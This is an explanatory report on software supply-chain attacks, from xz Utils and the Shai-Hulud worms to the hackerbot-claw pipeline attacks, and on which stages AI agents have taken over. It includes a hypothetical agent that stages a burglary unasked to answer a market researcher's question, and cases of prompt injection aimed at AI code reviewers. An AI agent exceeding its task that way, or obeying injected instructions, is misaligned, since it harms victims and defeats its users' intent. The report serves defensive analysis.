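# Autonomous AI-driven supply-chain attacks: which stages agents have taken over from human operators

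## What a software supply-chain attack involves

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust and use, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each victim separately. Victims bring in the malicious code themselves, usually in a routine update or in one of the many ready-made parts of a modern program. The standard example is SolarWinds, a US company whose software helps organisations manage their networks. In an attack that came to light in 2020, Russian government hackers tampered with the system that turned the company's source code into a finished product. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the source code stayed clean, the update carried the company's genuine signature, and about 18,000 customers installed it.

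Until 2025, people did nearly all the skilled work in such attacks. Since then, AI agents (AI models that can carry out long series of actions by themselves) have taken over some of it, though the amount varies widely between attacks.

Writers disagree about what counts as a software supply-chain attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes the 2023 attacks on MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product. The attackers reached more than 2,500 organisations through a zero-day, a flaw exploited before those who could fix it know about it, but nobody had tampered with the product. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on supply-chain security, would exclude that case because it requires the attacker both to introduce a change upstream, at the supplier, and to exploit it downstream, at the supplier's users. The stages below follow this narrower pattern, and a lot of the labour goes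 into making the upstream change.

### Packages and the people who publish them

Developers usually build programs on packages, bundles of ready-made code that each do a job such as handling dates or connecting to a database. Their tools download packages from public stores called package registries, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby. Packages rely on other packages, so a developer who asks for one may receive dozens. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites an estimate that installing the average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 packages by other people. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* reports that the commercial programs audited by the security company Black Duck contained an average of well over a thousand open-source components, many of which no developer had deliberately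 chosen.

Almost anyone can add a package to a public registry. npm asks a new user for a username, an email address and a password. To publish, the user also needs either two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password) or an access token with permission to skip it, as npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages* explains. No editor reviews the code before publication. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, or over 350 a day.

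A package's maintainers are the people with the right to publish new versions of it. Tim Mackey of Black Duck told Help Net Security that teams of fewer than five people maintain the vast majority of open-source projects. The security of a package used in thousands of companies' products can therefore depend on how well one volunteer protects an email account.

What the attacker wants from that volunteer is a credential: a password, key or token that proves the right to act. A publishing credential lets its holder release package versions, and the registry can't tell whether the holder is the maintainer or a thief. Registries have been trying to make such credentials less useful to steal. npm now offers staged publishing, in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, but this remains optional. Tokens that skip the second factor can still publish directly.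 GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) sets the end of that for around January 2027. (GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, also runs npm.)

### Why installing can be enough

Malicious code in a package can run when someone installs the package, when another program loads it, or later, when that program calls the function containing the code. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) sorts attacks by these three moments. Installation suits attackers best because the code runs before anyone uses the package.

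Some packages must compile a component or fetch a file before they work, so npm let each package include scripts that ran automatically during installation. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* reports that only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts, but the scripts ran with all the privileges of the person installing, including access to that person's files and network connection. Because one installation pulls in dozens of packages, the script could belong to a package the developer had never heard of.

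In July 2026, npm version 12 stopped running install scripts from other people's packages unless the developer has approved them, a change GitHub had announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). This closes the fastest route for attackers when developers upgrade, but it doesn't stop malicious code that runs only when a program loads or uses the package.

Packages get installed on developers' laptops and in the build pipeline, often called CI/CD, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes a project's code. Each time someone proposes a change, the pipeline typically downloads the project and its packages onto a fresh machine and runs the tests. If the change is a release, it may also publish the result. To do this unattended, it needs its own credentials, perhaps for the registry and the company's cloud servers. The same machine therefore runs strangers' code and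 holds credentials worth stealing. In a March plan for securing its own pipeline service, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that the machines execute untrusted code, handle sensitive credentials and could at that time send data anywhere on the internet. It also observed that attackers had begun to target the pipelines as well as the software they build.

One remedy is trusted publishing, in which the registry recognises a project's pipeline directly, so the project stores no long-lived key. More than 50,000 PyPI projects used it by the end of 2025, though they accounted for only a little over a fifth of that year's uploads. Trusted publishing leaves fewer credentials to steal, but an attacker who controls the pipeline while it runs may still be able to publish through it.

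### The stages, and what they took from people

*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) lists 107 ways to carry out such an attack, linked to 94 real incidents. Most attacks follow the same order. GitHub divides recent ones into a first compromise, the theft of credentials and the spread of the malware. Dividing them further, into eight stages, makes it easier to see who did the work.

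The attacker first *chooses a target*, ideally a project that many others depend on and few people watch. For human teams, this was more tedious than difficult. PyPI alone has over 700,000 projects (Maria, 2026, *Dispatch from PyPI Land*), so a team could examine only a small fraction of them, chosen by popularity or by searching for one known kind of mistake.

The next stage is *finding a flaw or a credential*, which call for different people. Finding a new flaw has been work for specialists who read code closely, often for days or weeks without finding one. Getting a credential takes persuasion. Okta reports that in September 2025, attackers emailed a prolific npm maintainer that accounts with outdated two-factor details would be locked in two days. The maintainer believed it, and the attackers used the account to alter at least 18 packages. Persuasion can also take far longer, as when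 the person behind the backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool, spent more than two years earning a maintainer's trust.

*Exploiting* the weakness means using it to gain access. An exploit, the method or code that does this, seldom works the first time, so a human expert would test it, read the error and try again. An attacker with a stolen credential has little to do at this stage except log in. Phishing has probably stayed popular in large part because it replaces a scarce skill with a common one.

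The attacker then needs to keep control of the machine through a channel for sending orders and receiving results, which security people call command-and-control. Someone had to build the channel, keep it hidden and operate it. The need for an operator limits the attacker when an attack infects more machines than people can work on by hand. Early in 2026, a group tampered with the installers of DAEMON Tools, a program for working with disc images. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) describes how the group's software first surveyed the infected machines automatically, and how the group then installed tools for controlling a machine by hand only on those of selected victims.

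*Stealing further credentials* was already partly automated before agents. Malware can collect every key it finds on a disk, but it is less good at determining which keys still work, what each one opens, and which are worth using before the owner notices, so a person had to go through them.

Then the attacker *publishes the malicious artifact*, which can be a package, a container image (a program packed together with everything it needs to run), a dataset or an extension. The aim is for others to run or process it to the attacker's benefit. An attacker with a stolen publishing credential can release a new version of something popular. Without one, the attacker registers a new package, often under a name that resembles a well-known one. People had to write harmful code that looked ordinary, though it didn't have to be especially good if the aim was volume. *Backstabber's Knife Collection*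 (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) presents 174 malicious packages, gathered by hand, from attacks between late 2015 and late 2019. Sonatype (2026), a company that tracks open-source software, had logged more than 1.233 million by January 2026. The counting methods differ too much for the ratio to mean much, but publishing was clearly no longer the hard part.

*Spreading* relies mostly on the package ecosystem, whose users download the infected software. In March 2026 North Korean hackers released malicious versions of axios, an npm package with over 100 million downloads a week, after deceiving its maintainer. npm removed them within three hours, but Vanderlee and Carrera count victims in at least 15 industries among Google's customers. In some attacks the malware also uses each stolen publishing credential to infect more packages, with no person or AI involved, as the Shai-Hulud worm did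 in 2025.

Last, the attacker *uses the access*. Some uses need almost no labour. For example, the code inserted into the 18 npm packages in September 2025 watched for cryptocurrency payments and replaced the recipients' addresses with the attackers' own. Spying on a company or holding its data to ransom took much more work, because people had to find their way around an unfamiliar network, decide what mattered in it and, for ransom, negotiate. Criminals who lacked the staff for this sold the stolen credentials to others who had enough people.

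Human effort was therefore spread very unevenly across the stages. For years, ordinary software had handled much of the spreading and a good deal of the credential collection, but people were still essential for finding flaws, making exploits work, operating inside victims' machines and judging what was worth taking. An agent that takes over spreading changes little, while one that finds and exploits a new flaw without help does work that used to need an expert.

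### What an agent adds

An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools. Given a goal, the model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result and chooses again until it reaches the goal, gives up or hits a preset limit. Software developers use agents every day, and an attack uses the same abilities. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026) describes developers' agents reading a project's files, running its tests and proposing changes across many files at once.

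Unlike an agent, a script follows steps its author fixed in advance. Shai-Hulud was a script. It worked quickly and without breaks, but it could do only what its author had foreseen. If a login page has changed, a script stops, while an agent can read the new page and try something else. A person using a chatbot can also adapt, but the chatbot only supplies text. The person has to copy the suggestion, run it, read the error and ask again, so the attack moves only as fast as that person works and pauses when they sleep.

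A supply-chain attack is a long job, so it matters a lot how long an agent can work without going astray. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by how long a task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's estimates in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer.

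Results on everyday work are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own and 35% of those needing four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Much of an attack is probably easier for agents because they can tell immediately whether a step, such as a login, has worked. Deciding whom to attack, or which of ten thousand stolen files is worth money, looks more like the work that models do badly.

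Failure also matters less to an attacker than to an employer, because agents can run in parallel. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a commercial version in which a lead agent assigns parts of a job to several others that work simultaneously. If an agent had a 5% chance of getting into any given project, and attempts were independent, trying a hundred projects would give it a more than 99% chance of at least one success. The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways, and a hundred clumsy attempts are easier to notice than one. But a human team would seldom have the resources to make a hundred attempts.

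Agents can also be the way into a supply-chain attack. Developers extend their coding agents with add-ons from shared registries, and a malicious add-on can misdirect every agent that installs it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares this to a poisoned package on PyPI. The instruction files that steer coding agents also travel between projects with little checking. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) found that about a tenth of those in a large sample of public projects were exact copies of files in unrelated projects. Agents can also choose bad packages. Vanderlee and Carrera mention a coding agent that helped add a malicious North Korean package to a legitimate cryptocurrency project. In all these cases the agent is misled, and a person may have planned and run the entire attack by hand. They don't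 show which stages agents have taken over, so they matter here only when an attacking agent used one of these methods itself.

### The human role, in four steps

The word "autonomous" covers too many situations to be very useful for comparing attacks. A four-step scale, ordered by what people still did, works better and is easier to illustrate with a burglary than with software.

A software supply-chain attack reaches a company through something it trusts, such as a software package. Similarly, a burglar who wants to steal and sell a jeweller's client list could target the jeweller's cleaning firm, which has keys to the locked office where the list is kept. In this example, the burglar has an AI agent that can search the web, write letters, make phone calls and hire couriers.

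1. *People perform each step.* The burglar picks the shop, charms a cleaner into lending the key and goes in at night. The agent looks up opening hours and improves the wording of a letter.
2. *People approve key decisions.* The agent compares shops, recommends one, finds out who cleans it and obtains a copy of the key. It then asks whether to go ahead, and the burglar says yes.
3. *People only set the goal.* On Monday the burglar asks for a jeweller's client list, any jeweller's, and on Friday it arrives. The agent chose the shop, got the key and sent a courier in.
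4. *No person intended an attack.* A market researcher asks the agent how many clients a typical jeweller has. Published figures don't exist, so the agent gets hold of a cleaner's key and has a courier photograph a list. The researcher wanted a number and hears about the burglary afterwards.

The fourth step also includes exercises that go wrong. If people tell an agent to break into a practice building and it breaks into a real one next door, they asked for a break-in, but nobody intended an attack on the neighbour.

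In real cases, the second and third steps are the hardest to tell apart. An attacker who approves every request without reading it is formally approving decisions but in practice has only set a goal. One attack can also sit on different steps at different stages. For example, an agent might find the flaw on its own, while a person decides what to do with the stolen data. It therefore makes sense to ask about the human role at each stage before labeling the whole attack.

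"End to end" is a separate, stricter test that requires the agent to do every stage, from choosing a target to using the access, with no human action in between. The Monday-to-Friday burglary passes if the agent also sells the list. If the burglar had named the shop, the agent would still have been working from only a goal, but the attack would not count as end to end because a person would have chosen the target.

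The test is hard to pass because the agent must succeed at every stage. An agent that succeeded at each of the eight stages 80% of the time would complete all eight only about 17% of the time. A person who supplies a password or points out a mistake at the right moment can rescue a run that would otherwise have failed, and an account of the attack that omits this help will make the agent look far more capable than it was.

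## Two attacks without AI agents: xz Utils and Shai-Hulud

How much an agent adds to an attack depends on how much people could already do without one. The xz Utils attack and the Shai-Hulud worms are useful comparisons because they used human labour differently. Whoever was behind the xz attack spent more than two years planting one backdoor by hand. The people behind Shai-Hulud wrote a program that infected packages automatically, and in May 2026 a descendant of it published 639 malicious package versions in about an hour.

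### xz Utils: two years for one backdoor

The xz compression tool comes with most Linux systems. In 2021 Lasse Collin was maintaining it as an unpaid hobby. That October, someone using the name Jia Tan emailed the project a small, harmless change. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (research!rsc, 2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, follows the persona from that email to its exposure.

Jia Tan kept sending useful work, which Collin accepted. In April 2022, complaints under other names began to appear on the project's mailing list. "Jigar Kumar" wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer, and "Dennis Ens" suggested that Collin give up one of the two versions of the software. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited how much attention the project got, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the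 complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so they were probably fakes made to push Collin into sharing control. By the end of December 2022, 14 months after the first email, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

Over the next 14 months, Jia Tan built releases, dealt with other contributors and took control of the project's web page. Another persona, "Hans Jansen", contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later exploited. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan hid the malicious code among the project's test files, and published it the next day in version 5.6.0. One part was only in the release archive, so anyone reading the public source code would have missed it.

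The real target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. On Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other Linux systems, OpenSSH indirectly loaded xz code. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run any command on these systems without logging in. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) says nobody has seen it used, so the attacker's plans remain unknown.

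After publishing the backdoor, Jia Tan still needed the people who assemble Linux systems to adopt the new version. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to ask for it, and accounts with previously unseen names lobbied Debian. In early March, Red Hat's tests began showing errors caused by the backdoor, and within five days Jia Tan had published a misleading fix followed by a repaired version of the malicious files. Meanwhile, other developers had removed the link between OpenSSH and xz for tidiness, a change that would have defeated the attack once Linux systems adopted it.

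Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the xz backdoor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing that logins on a pre-release version of Debian used too much processor time. A failed login that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took about 0.8. Freund first suspected Debian's copy of xz, then traced the problem to the xz project itself. Freund, who wrote "I am *not* a security researcher", disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first malicious release. By then, the malicious versions had reached mostly pre-release systems.

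Jia Tan spent about half of the 29 months between the first email and the disclosure winning maintainer rights, and most of the rest using them innocently. Publishing the malicious version took a day. These figures are calendar time, not hours worked. Nobody outside the operation knows how many people were behind Jia Tan, and one person could perhaps have done it part-time. A script of that period couldn't have kept up a plausible conversation with a tired volunteer for a year, or explained away an unexpected bug in a few days.

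### Shai-Hulud: code that publishes itself

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It first struck npm in September 2025. Two security companies give different accounts of how it began, but in both, people took the first step. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of Palo Alto Networks, thinks it may have begun with phishing emails that imitated npm. Fluid Attacks says the attackers infected the first 49 packages themselves, probably with publishing credentials stolen in an earlier attack on Nx, a build tool. Details in those package files pointed to a version of Linux that is popular with security testers and hackers but unusual among ordinary developers.

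After that, the code ran on its own. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials and posted them in a public GitHub repository (an online store for a project's code) under the victim's account. If it found an npm publishing credential, it logged in as the victim, looked up the other packages that person maintained, added itself to each and published new versions. Anyone who installed one of those versions could become the next victim. None of this needed judgment, because the registry supplies an exact list of the packages an account can publish.

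Counts of the affected packages differ, mostly because writers count different things. Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) reports that GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure probably refers to versions. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard told Decipher that people took this attack more seriously than the near-weekly ones before it because it stole infrastructure credentials rather than cryptocurrency. The removals stopped this wave, and GitHub believes that without them the worm could have led to an endless stream of attacks.

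Defenders focused on how human developers log in and publish packages. An alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), called for phishing-resistant login methods on all developer accounts. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* promised stricter authentication and better support for trusted publishing.

A reworked version of the worm appeared in November. It now ran before installation had finished, behaved differently in build pipelines, and opened a command-and-control channel that let its operators run commands on infected machines. If it could find neither credentials nor a way to send out stolen data, it tried to destroy the user's files. Unit 42 counted more than 25,000 malicious repositories across about 350 users. Expel's *Stories from the SOC* lists popular projects from Zapier, PostHog and Postman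 among the hundreds of compromised packages.

That redesign took about two months and appears to have been human work. In GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), Madison Ficorilli describes the operators as an organised adversary that studied the community's defences and quickly adapted to them. Ficorilli adds that attackers can hold back some stolen credentials and use them to start a new campaign weeks or months later. The worm spread on its own within each wave, while its operators decided what the next wave should do.

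### From Trivy to LiteLLM in March 2026

TeamPCP, a criminal group already known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems, showed how much access an attacker could gain from one stolen credential. Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner, checks software for known security flaws. Many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines, on machines that also hold valuable credentials.

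The March attack reused access stolen in February. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline in late February and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the surviving access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of an add-on that runs Trivy in other people's pipelines. Projects that had changed nothing began running the attackers' code, and their output looked normal because the real scan still ran afterwards.

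The team contained the attack in about three hours, but the attacker returned on 22 March, published malicious container images and exposed Aqua's internal repositories. In its timeline, Aqua treats the February and March intruders as the same attacker, but it is more cautious about who that was. The malware carried TeamPCP's name, which could have been a false flag, though Aqua found enough overlap with the group's earlier tools to make the attribution plausible.

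The stolen credentials were soon used elsewhere. The day after the attack on Trivy, *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise* (Eriksen, 2026) listed 47 npm packages infected by a new worm that appeared to come from the same attacker. On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface, appeared on PyPI. They stayed up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

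Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how they think the attack happened. LiteLLM's pipeline ran whatever version of Trivy was current as a security check. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held long-lived PyPI publishing credentials. The compromised scanner could read them, and the attacker then uploaded the malicious versions directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's source code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) is slightly more cautious, putting "we believe" before the Trivy explanation, but neither account suggests another cause.

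A mistake in one project's pipeline in February led to malicious code in an unrelated package less than four weeks later. Software collected the credentials at every step, but people probably still had to notice that one of them gave access to LiteLLM and decide that it was worth using. LiteLLM afterwards rebuilt its release process with isolated steps and short-lived credentials. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 October an attacker compromised the release pipeline again and published another version containing malware that stole credentials.

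### Mini Shai-Hulud and TanStack

In April 2026 a new series of worms, called Mini Shai-Hulud, began to appear. On 29 April one hit four packages that together had about 570,000 weekly downloads and are used by developers who work with the business software company SAP. Unit 42 links the worms to TeamPCP through unusual code that recurs from wave to wave.

The best-known wave came on 11 May and hit TanStack, a family of free packages for building web applications. One of these packages has over 12 million downloads a week. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions across 42 packages in six minutes. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) adds that each package received two of them.

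Earlier waves had begun with a stolen or phished credential, but TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) found that nobody had stolen an npm token. The attacker had to combine three weaknesses, all of kinds that specialists already knew about. The pipeline ran an outsider's proposed change with too much trust, files saved by that run could reach a later release, and code running during the release could take the short-lived credential that the pipeline used for publishing. The attacker prepared the attack on 10 and 11 May, and the planted files went unused for eight hours, until a maintainer made an ordinary change and unknowingly started the release.

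The TanStack attack took the most skilled human work of the Shai-Hulud attacks, because someone had to read the project's pipeline, see that three separate weaknesses could be combined, and set up an attack that would run without further help. Publishing the packages was easier and took six minutes. The malicious versions were hard to tell from legitimate releases because each carried a valid provenance certificate, a signed record of which build pipeline produced a package. Unit 42 knows of no earlier worm that published npm packages with valid certificates of this grade. The certificates were accurate, since TanStack's own pipeline had built the packages while it contained the attacker's files. On 1 June, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to get past code review, and Red Hat's pipeline released at least 32 more malicious packages with valid certificates. A valid certificate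 therefore doesn't by itself show that a package is safe.

The worm spread from TanStack as its predecessors had. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had recorded 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages, as well as some on PyPI. The victims included the AI company Mistral, the automation company UiPath and a set of 19 packages for aviation data. The worm seems to have spread wherever it found credentials, rather than to chosen targets. *Mini Shai-Hulud worm turns public, NCC Group warns* (Salivio, 2026) reports a later count by the security company NCC Group of about 404 versions, in packages with a combined 518 million weekly downloads. The download figure reflects the packages' normal popularity, and the number of people who installed a malicious version was certainly far smaller.

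A further wave on 19 May went back to the simpler method of taking over one maintainer's account. It produced the 639 versions, across 323 packages, in about an hour. A person updating packages by hand might manage a few dozen in that time.

### What people did with the stolen access

Victims' accounts suggest that the automated part was much faster than the rest. At Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, the malicious code first ran at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, a minute after the first malicious TanStack version appeared. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the company replaced the credentials it thought were exposed but missed one, which nobody used for 60 hours. On 14 May an attacker used it to begin altering code and then copied all of the company's repositories. Grafana Labs received a ransom demand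 on 15 May and refused to pay.

The 60-hour delay is consistent with people having to sort through the stolen data by hand, though an attacker may also wait on purpose. The attackers may also have handed the credentials to others, since Dataminr (2026) reports that TeamPCP passed stolen credentials to the ransomware operation Vect and the extortion group LAPSUS$.

The attack did less damage at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. The company found no sign that anyone had accessed user data or misused the credentials. But the repositories held certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and told all Mac users to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June. It had already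 started rolling out settings that would have blocked the download, but the two devices hadn't received them yet.

The malware could also respond crudely to defenders without an operator. If a victim cancelled the stolen GitHub credential, a program left on the machine would delete the user's files. The attackers had anticipated the victim's most likely move and scripted the response in advance.

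On 12 May, the day after the TanStack attack, TeamPCP published the worm's source code on GitHub. OX Security, one of the first companies to find the code, analysed it in *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source*. SC World's *TeamPCP releases 'vibe coded' Shai-Hulud source code, issues challenge* reports that the group also offered $1,000 for the biggest supply-chain attack. Security Boulevard's *TeamPCP Takes Cover by Releasing Source Code on GitHub, Spurs Copycats* (2026) reports OX Security's suggestion that the release may have been meant to obscure who was behind later attacks. The release did make the Red Hat attack harder to attribute. The malware in those packages was substantially the same as the released code, and Unit 42 couldn't determine whether TeamPCP or an imitator had used it.

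The first imitators had little reach. TechNadu's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge in NPM Supply Chain* describes four packages with about 2,600 weekly downloads in total, some apparently relying on developers to mistype a name. The imitators had the same automated publishing and spreading as TeamPCP but lacked access to a widely used package.

### Which stages still needed people

| Stage | xz Utils | Shai-Hulud worms and TeamPCP |
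| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a target | People | People for the first packages, then whatever the worm's victims could publish |
| Finding a flaw or a credential | People, over 14 months of building trust | People for the way in, by phishing, reusing stolen credentials or studying a pipeline |
| Exploiting it | People, using rights the maintainer had granted | People for the first entry, scripts for every later victim |
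| Command-and-control | Built into the backdoor; no known use | Scripts set it up, with people able to send orders |
| Stealing further credentials | None known | Scripts |
| Publishing the malicious artifact | People | Scripts |
| Spreading | People, by lobbying Linux developers | Scripts |
| Using the access | Never reached | People, including other criminal groups |

The stages in the lower middle of this table were clearly already automated before attackers used agents, at least on npm. Microsoft has analysed another npm worm, from 2026, that performs the same sequence of steps with a stolen publishing credential. The tasks left for an agent to take over were ones like spotting the combination of weaknesses at TanStack.

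The two attacks also differed in how long they went unnoticed. The worms spread fast and were easy to notice, and defenders usually began removing packages within hours. The xz backdoor went undetected for five weeks, even by people investigating the errors it caused, and might have lasted much longer if it hadn't also caused a half-second delay. Winning trust by hand was slow, but a successful backdoor could have been far more useful to the attacker than hundreds of infected packages that registries soon delete.

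### Language models as authors of the code

None of these attacks is known to have used an agent to run the operation, but language models probably wrote some of the code. The evidence for this is weak for the September 2025 worm. Unit 42 had "moderate confidence" that a model helped with one script, because of its comments and emojis, but people write those too, and the script was only one part of the malware.

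The criminals who released the code for Mini Shai-Hulud claimed in an accompanying note that it was written with AI. The Register (2026) reproduced the note: "Is it vibe coded? Yes. Does it work? Let results speak." Vibe coding means describing a program to a model and accepting what it writes with little or no checking. Criminals issuing a public challenge aren't reliable witnesses, and it is unclear from the note how much of the worm was vibe coded. However, they had no obvious reason to credit a machine with their own work.

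The pace of the campaign is weak evidence for them. The 2025 waves were two months apart, and four more followed between 22 April and 19 May 2026, but the April and May worms shared custom code, and reusing a working program saves time whoever wrote it. In both the SAP and TanStack attacks, the attackers also labelled malicious changes as the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They had typed in the false name themselves, presumably because developers are now used to seeing it, so the label is not evidence that AI was involved.

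The earlier attack on Nx, which may have supplied the stolen credentials that started Shai-Hulud, came closest to using AI reasoning during an attack. According to Unit 42, the attackers used AI command-line tools for reconnaissance. A model could thus help look for things worth stealing, but people had chosen the target and built the malware that used the model.

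## hackerbot-claw and the open-source build pipelines

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked the build pipelines of several well-known projects, including some run by Microsoft and Datadog. It appeared to rely on AI far more than the Nx attackers had, and its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. The campaign included the first takeover of Trivy, and in March attackers used access left over from that takeover.

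Investigators have a fairly good record of what the account did because most of it happened in public. They have much less evidence about who or what chose the actions, so "the attacker" here could be a person, an agent or both.

### The mistake in the pipelines

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub by submitting a pull request, and the pipeline usually tests it before a maintainer looks at it. Since the proposer may be a stranger, GitHub normally runs these tests with few permissions and without the project's credentials. Some tasks, such as sorting proposals or commenting on them, need more access, so GitHub also offers a mode that runs the job with the project's own permissions. This is safe only if the job never runs code from the proposal.

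Several of the projects that hackerbot-claw attacked had broken this rule, and their pipelines ran strangers' code with the project's permissions. Others inserted text written by strangers into a command, so the machine ran part of it as an instruction. Some also let any GitHub user start a privileged job by posting a comment. Genkin (2026), in *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, notes that the attacker needed no zero-days because all the mistakes were in how projects had set up their pipelines. Specialists had warned about these mistakes for years.

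Trivy's mistake was easy to miss. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, found a comment in the pipeline file saying that code from proposals never ran. It did run, because the pipeline loaded one of its own components from the proposal. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the company's automatic scanner flagged Trivy's pipeline on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack. Finding mistakes of this kind therefore did not require an expert or a language model.

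### From scanning to stolen credentials

The account was created on 20 February. The attacker spent the next week working on its public profile, including a scoreboard that updated itself after attacks, and first attacked a project on 27 February. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) dates the attacks from 21 February, which counts the preparation as part of the attacks.

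*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), published on 1 March, reconstructs the attacks in detail. The account's profile listed 47 vulnerability patterns in nine classes and described a routine of scanning public repositories for matches and submitting exploits. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* repeats a claim that the account had scanned about 47,000 repositories. When it found a match, the attacker copied the project, added a malicious payload and submitted the result as a pull request. In several cases it also posted a comment to start the vulnerable job. The payload then fetched a second program from the attacker's server, and in the worst cases the attacker stole a credential.

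Counts of the targets and successes vary a lot. Sharma's article alone gives at least four successes out of seven targets, at least six, and five out of seven. Cohen counted six targets and confirmed that code ran at three. The best count of attempts probably comes from one of the victims. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, uses GitHub's log of the account's activity and lists 16 pull requests, two other posts and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March.

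The number of successes depends partly on what counts as proof. Sharma inferred that code had probably run at Microsoft because a step that should have taken milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes. Cohen treated Microsoft and Datadog as unconfirmed, but Datadog has since confirmed its case, bringing the confirmed total to four.

| Project | What the attacker tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
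| datadog-iac-scanner (Datadog) | Text that the pipeline treated as a command | Code ran, but Datadog's rules contained it |
| datadog-agent (Datadog) | Instructions aimed at an AI model that sorts bug reports | The model ignored them twice |
| ai-discovery-agent (Microsoft) | Text that the pipeline treated as a command | Code probably ran |
| awesome-go | Malicious code in a proposal | Code ran, and the attacker stole a credential |
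| Trivy (Aqua Security) | Malicious code in a proposal | Full takeover |
| ambient-code platform | Instructions aimed at an AI code reviewer | The reviewer ignored them twice |
| Akri (Cloud Native Computing Foundation) | Malicious code in a proposal | Code ran, with no confirmed theft |
| RustPython | Text that the pipeline treated as a command | The command started, then failed on an encoding error |

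At Datadog, which makes monitoring software, the first malicious command ran 17 seconds after the pull request appeared, and failed. The company's AI-based code checker raised an alert about 16 seconds later, too late to prevent the command from running. The attacker sent a revised version after 18 minutes, which added a harmless change to a side branch. It got no further because Datadog's rules stop pipelines from changing a project's main code, and the job had no important secrets to steal. Engineers merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt.

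### Six attempts on awesome-go

The clearest case of adaptation is awesome-go, a list of packages for the Go programming language and one of the most popular repositories on GitHub. Sharma counts six attempts over 18 hours, the first four of which failed for technical reasons. Cohen reads those four as probes to find which automated jobs would respond, since they all came within half an hour and each stayed open for under a minute. Either way, the attacker used what it had learned. The fifth attempt ran the attacker's code, and 11 minutes later the sixth also sent the project's credential to the attacker's server.

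That credential let its holder change the project's code and accept proposals. It expired after about an hour, and Cohen couldn't establish whether the attacker had used it.

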